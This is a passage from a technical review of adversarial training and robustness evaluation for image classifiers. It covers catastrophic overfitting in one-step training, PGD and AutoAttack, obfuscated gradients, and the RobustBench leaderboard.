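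Their explanation is that a random start followed by clipping shortens the perturbation, which keeps it closer to the region where the loss is linear. At ε = 8 and α = 10, the perturbation has about the same Euclidean length as an FGSM step of 7. They also trained with FGSM steps of 7 and no random start, stopping each run before any collapse. Accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with the random start.

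### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to test the network with PGD on a few training images as it learns and stop when accuracy drops. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, this kept robust accuracy at 38.86% for plain FGSM training, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training ended early.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. Their method, GradAlign, prevented the collapse even at ε = 32. However, the penalty requires computing the gradient of a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than with FGSM and removes much of the speed advantage of one-step training.

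Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020) found in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* that networks trained with Wong and colleagues' method often developed gradient masking, so they resisted PGD but not an attack that works without gradients. Their version adds random noise to the image, measures the perturbation limit from the noisy image, and puts a layer of learned noise in front of the network.

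de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, took the noise further. Their N-FGSM draws noise of up to 2ε, takes a step of ε from the noisy image and does not clip the result, so a training image can lie 3ε from the original. Clipping, they found, cancels part of the gradient step and leaves the image closer to one with plain random noise. N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign in their tests and was three times as fast.

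The latest account of catastrophic overfitting, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), focuses on the network's weights. Pan saved a copy of a network every 25 batches and found that its robustness collapsed over about 75 batches. In a similar series with a copy every 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% between two copies, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

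Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which hardly changed during the collapse and stayed robust. Along the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Minimizing the training loss therefore may not keep the weights near a robust solution.

The remedy is to replace the weights with their running average when accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops by more than a set amount. Pan's one-step method, which also penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked images, collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without this reset and in none with it. The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well. It also relies on PGD to detect the drop in accuracy, so one-step training with the reset still needs a multi-step attack.

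### What robust models train with now

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast methods with PGD training under the same conditions. They used one small network per dataset, 100 epochs and no extra data. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy under AutoAttack as the measure of robustness:

| Training | Clean images | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
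| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 5,612 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |

NuAT, a one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, came within half a point of the best PGD result and took about 40% as long. Comparing it with the plain PGD row would unfairly favour NuAT, because the benchmark applies weight averaging to the fast methods but not to plain PGD. Even plain FGSM kept 37% accuracy under attack, because for every method, Pan and Yao select the version of the network that did best under ten-step PGD on held-out images.

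The large models at the top of the leaderboards are harder to compare. Pan and Yao call PGD training the de facto standard, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes multi-step PGD as the typical way to approximate the inner maximisation, though its own robust models use free training. These descriptions of common practice are weaker evidence than a count of the attacks used to train the leading models.

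The leading models differ from the 2017 network in scale and data. Pan and Yao report that these models increasingly train on hundreds of millions of generated images, and warn that so much synthetic data can blur the distinction between training and test images and make robustness look better than it is. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes four robust ImageNet models with a budget of ε = 4, three of which trained for 300 epochs with strong data augmentation. In a run that long, each additional attack step adds about as much computation as another 300 epochs of ordinary training.

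## How did PGD become the standard test of defences, and is it still enough?

Anyone who proposes a defence has to show that attackers can't find adversarial images, but nobody can check every image in the ball. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no fast general method is known. Researchers instead run an attack and measure the share of images the network still labels correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD was strong enough to make the bound informative, and PGD soon became the most popular way to test a defence.

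### A claim about every gradient attack

PGD is a first-order attack, which means it uses the gradient of the loss but no higher derivatives. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached similar losses from many random starts, so they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would also be robust to every other first-order attack. They compared this with cryptography, where a cipher only has to resist attackers with a realistic amount of computation. Nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses first-order methods, so they thought attackers were unlikely to have anything better. They expected attackers who can't see the gradient to do worse.

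As a check, Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD with a different loss, the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the true class's logit. It was slightly weaker than PGD with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 it left 46.8% accuracy after 30 steps, compared with 45.8% for cross-entropy after 20. On MNIST it left 94.0%, compared with 93.2% for cross-entropy, both after 40 steps.

They then invited other researchers to do better. For the contest described in *mnist challenge* (2017), they published a robust network's design and training code but kept its weights secret. They also posted a digital fingerprint of the weights file, which would reveal any later change to it. Contestants submitted adversarial versions of the test digits at ε = 0.3. The group released the weights in October 2017 and opened a second contest, for white-box attacks, in November.

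In the second contest, their own opening entries cut the network's accuracy to 92.52% with 100 steps of PGD and to 89.62% with 50 restarts. After almost four years of attempts, the best entry, from August 2021, cut it to 88.00%. It fooled the network on only 162 more of the 10,000 digits than PGD with 50 restarts did, which is good support for the conjecture on this one network. The expectation about attackers without gradients held up less well. Square Attack, which changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help, cut accuracy to 88.25%, lower than PGD with 50 restarts.

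A similar contest, *cifar10 challenge* (2017), used a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8. The organisers' own transferred images remained the best entry while the weights were secret, reducing the network's accuracy to 63.39%.

### Seven of nine defences

By early 2018, researchers routinely tested new defences with multi-step gradient attacks, and many defences seemed to survive. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine defences at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Athalye and colleagues found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradients that are missing, random, or too large or small to be useful to an attacker. They broke six of these defences completely and one partly.

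Athalye and colleagues still used iterative gradient attacks, with between 100 and 10,000 iterations, but they repaired the gradient first. One defence, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. The encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding in the forward pass and used a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass. The defence's designers had combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8 pixel levels. This attack cut accuracy to 30%, below the 47% that PGD training achieved without the encoding.

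Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said that an attack covering more of the random choices would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

Only two of the nine defences had usable gradients, and both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of PGD training below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. The other defence, cascade adversarial training, also kept its claimed accuracy, but that was only about 15% at half the perturbation budget.

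These results were good for PGD training and bad for PGD as an off-the-shelf test, since an unmodified attack would have passed several worthless defences. Athalye and colleagues listed signs that an attack is failing because of its gradient:

- One-step attacks beat multi-step attacks.
- Attacks without access to the model beat white-box attacks.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited.
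- Random sampling finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Thermometer encoding showed one of these signs in its designers' own tests. Adversarial images transferred from another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

### The 2019 guidance

Mądry, Kurakin and Goodfellow, who helped develop PGD, BIM and FGSM, also helped set the rules for using them in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which they wrote with Carlini and five others. For an L∞ budget, Carlini and colleagues recommend starting from PGD but never running it "out-of-the-box without modification", because earlier researchers tuned its settings on other networks and a new defence may need different ones. They consider a test "of very limited utility" if the attacker ignores how the defence works.

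Much of their advice is about checking that the attack has finished. They recommend starting from a random offset, trying several step sizes, and then doubling the number of iterations to confirm that the network misclassifies no more images. They also advise against relying only on the attack used in training, because the network may have learned to resist that specific attack, and they say FGSM should never be the only test. Running both BIM and PGD adds little because the two are nearly identical apart from the random start, so they recommend adding an attack that uses no gradients and one that transfers images from a similar network.

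They also ask evaluators to combine attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools the model on 30 of 100 images and another fools it on a different 30. Each attack alone leaves 70% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both on every image leaves only 40%.

Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to follow their checklist mechanically. They wrote that some useless defences would satisfy every item, while PGD training, one of the strongest defences known, did not satisfy them all. A year later Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidance could badly overestimate robustness. They blamed the lack of a test that works reliably without tuning.

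### Logit pairing and the ten-step test

Adversarial logit pairing shows what tuning an attack can reveal. This logit penalty seemed to raise Kannan and colleagues' ImageNet accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 27.9%. They tried eight targeted attacks, including PGD, at budgets up to ε = 16, and reported the lowest accuracy.

However, none of these attacks took more than ten steps, and Kannan and colleagues used steps of at most 2 levels. Ten such steps move a pixel value by at most 20 levels, but the allowed range is 32 levels wide. After a uniform random start, three in eight pixel values are too far from a given end of that range to reach it.

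Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network released with the defence's code. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20, the code's default, to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran PGD until it converged, for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of the images. An untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.1%. They reported no restarts, so the extra steps alone seem to have been enough.

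Their plots of the loss suggest why ten steps had looked sufficient. Around some images, logit pairing had made the loss lower and bumpier, so the attack took longer to increase it. Adversarial images still existed within the budget, but finding them took more computation.

Kannan and colleagues told them that the 27.9% came from other, unreleased networks. The 0.6% therefore shows that the published network was not robust, but it is not a direct retest of the original figure.

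Mosbach and colleagues tested a different released network, which Kannan's group had adapted to Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of the dataset. They used restarts as well as extra steps. The table compares it with a network that they had trained only on attacked images, at ε = 16 and with random target classes:

| PGD attack | Logit pairing, released network | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
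| 10 steps of size 2, one run | 31.8% | 25.5% |
| 400 steps of size 4, one run | 10.0% | 19.5% |
| 400 steps of size 4, 100 runs | 3.6% | 16.3% |

The weak ten-step attack ranked the two defences in the wrong order. It made logit pairing look 6 points better, but under the strongest attack logit pairing was almost 13 points worse. The networks differed in their training data, and the released one was far more accurate on clean images (72.0% against 41.2%), so the table does not isolate the effect of logit pairing.

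Mosbach and colleagues made a closer comparison by adding logit pairing to their own adversarially trained network. Accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 16.3% to 16.5%, while clean accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Logit pairing helped more on CIFAR-10 when training mixed clean and attacked images, raising accuracy under attack from 7.3% to 10.5%. Logit pairing may therefore help a little, but much less than the 2018 results suggested.

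### Why 20 steps can be too few, and 1,000 no better

Extra steps helped against logit pairing because the attack was still making progress. Croce and Hein found that on many other networks the loss stops rising after a few iterations, so running the attack longer with the same settings adds little. They therefore consider the number of iterations a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

Part of the problem is the fixed step size, which can make an attack step back and forth across a peak in the loss. Smaller steps would then bring it closer to the peak, but an attack that used only very small steps might never cross the ball.

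Croce and Hein's variant, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check did not halve the step size and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the attack returns to the image with the highest loss so far. It carries over part of each previous move, as momentum attacks do. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

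The other problem is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to zero when the network is extremely confident. Croce and Hein replaced it with the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first belongs to the true class. The DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes neither the predicted label nor the DLR. But the probability of a wrong label falls from about 0.13 to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero too.

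Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. With cross-entropy loss, the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best left the networks with an average accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size, left them with 54.00% using the same loss and 48.53% using the DLR loss. Changing the loss lowered average accuracy by more than five points, while adapting the step size lowered it by less than one. A 20-step PGD test with cross-entropy can therefore overstate robustness even when its step size is well chosen.

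### Four attacks in a row

AutoAttack, the set of attacks that Croce and Hein released in 2020, combines both improvements with two attacks of other kinds:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, one run of 100 iterations.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR, one run for each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine target classes.
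4. Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries to the network and no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed, and an image counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. Nobody has to choose a step size, so a defence's designers can't accidentally weaken the test by choosing a bad one.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. It lowered the reported robust accuracy of 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight of those. The designers of the remaining network had tested it with 180 restarts of a PGD variant, and their result differed from AutoAttack's by only 0.03 points.

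Their figures for individual attacks show where the earlier tests had gone wrong. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8:

| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (2017) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
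| Wang and Zhang's larger reported figure | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 26.93% |

PGD training ranked last of the four by a wide margin in the published figures, but first under AutoAttack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy still ranked the four incorrectly, even though it adjusted its own step size, so the choice of loss was decisive for these networks. But on the 2017 network, the two losses produced almost the same result, and the whole set of attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.71 points more than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

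This suggests a narrower version of the 2017 conjecture. PGD with cross-entropy estimates robustness almost correctly for networks trained on strong PGD images, but it can be wrong by 40 points for networks trained in other ways, which include most new defences.

No single attack in the set was reliable either. One network kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% under the targeted DLR attack. Square Attack did best on most of the MNIST networks.

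An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and for a few networks mathematical proofs also provide a lower bound. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the bounds were 32.24% and 32.64%. AutoAttack's estimates were therefore within 0.64 percentage points of the true robust accuracy for both networks. However, the designers had trained these networks to make proofs possible, which may also make them easier to attack well.

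### The leaderboard and its limits

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, the public leaderboard of robust models, around AutoAttack. They run the evaluation themselves instead of accepting the designers' figures. They fix the budgets at ε = 8 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and ε = 4 for ImageNet. When another attack reduces a model's accuracy more than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows the lower accuracy beside the AutoAttack result.

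Croce and colleagues admit to their leaderboard only networks that have useful gradients, contain no randomness and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude the three kinds of design that Athalye and colleagues had found to cause obfuscated gradients. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the leaderboard, but they know of no standard test that works on the excluded defences.

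The 2017 CIFAR-10 network offers a long record of how an accuracy estimate changes as attacks improve:

| Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | PGD, 20 steps, in the original paper | 45.8% |
| December 2017 | PGD, 20 steps, on the contest network | 47.04% |
| August 2018 | PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 45.21% |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
| 2019 | MultiTargeted | 44.03% |
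| 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |
| April 2026 | Lowest accuracy on the leaderboard | 44.04% |

The figures of 45.8% and 47.04% probably come from different networks that Mądry's group trained with the same method, so the rise does not mean that the attack got weaker. The original paper gives 87.3% accuracy on clean images, while the leaderboard gives 87.14%. On the contest network, 20-step PGD had overstated robust accuracy by 3 points, and most of that correction came within nine months. Tashiro and colleagues reported 43.99% in 2020, which is five fewer correctly classified images than AutoAttack left.

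By April 2026 RobustBench ranked this network 79th of 99 entries for CIFAR-10. Nineteen later defences ranked below it, although some aimed at faster training, smaller networks or provable robustness. The top entry, from 2024, kept 73.71% accuracy under attack after training with 300 million synthetic images.

The leaderboard also shows where AutoAttack falls short. For 16 of the 99 entries, another attack has produced a lower accuracy, and for four of them the difference is more than one percentage point. One of the four used an unusual activation function that made its gradients unreliable. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, but more restarts of Square Attack and one restart of Auto-PGD lowered that to 7.40%.

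In the other three cases, designers had added a component to a network that was already robust:

| Added component | Original network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

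MeanSparse removes small variations from a network's internal features, and a neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. Each component seemed to make its network more robust under AutoAttack, but under attacks adapted to the component, each network did worse than the original. The gap for the MeanSparse network is too small to mean much, because nobody had put the same extra effort into attacking the original, but its apparent gain of 1.57 points disappeared.

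The adapted attacks were simple. For the neural ODE block, adding images transferred from the original network was enough. For MeanSparse, the evaluators ran Auto-PGD with the repaired backward pass that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. AutoAttack can warn that its result may be unreliable, but it gave no warning for either MeanSparse network.

Most entries have the same accuracy in both columns, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may mean either that AutoAttack found nearly every adversarial image or that nobody has tried an attack designed for that network. Croce and colleagues therefore encourage researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and they note that new adaptive attacks have broken several defences whose designers had already tried to design their own.

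### Where PGD is still the default

According to *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, RobustBench is the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. A PGD result alone is now only a first check on a claim about an image classifier's final robust accuracy. Croce and Hein describe even AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and the adapted attacks on the RobustBench leaderboard support their view.

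PGD remains the default when speed matters more than a difference of a few percentage points in measured robustness. An image that resists AutoAttack goes through 1,000 iterations of Auto-PGD, 900 of FAB and 5,000 Square Attack queries, while a ten-step PGD test needs ten gradients. Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark used PGD to choose a version of each network and AutoAttack to rank the results. PGD is a reasonable choice for such repeated checks during training unless the network has learned to mask its gradient, in which case the version chosen may be the one that masks it best.

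Evaluators also usually start with PGD when they test defences that RobustBench excludes. If a defence has random components, they can average the gradient over many random draws at each step. Croce and Hein did this with 20 draws when they tested randomised defences with AutoAttack. In all nine cases, accuracy was lower than the designers had reported, and in seven it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

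Models that don't classify need a different loss. AutoAttack's targeted DLR uses the four highest logits, so it suits only classifiers with at least four classes. The PGD loop works with any loss that has a useful gradient, so an evaluator can keep the steps and projection and replace the loss. The evaluator must then tune the step size, number of iterations and restarts by hand, which AutoAttack was meant to make unnecessary.
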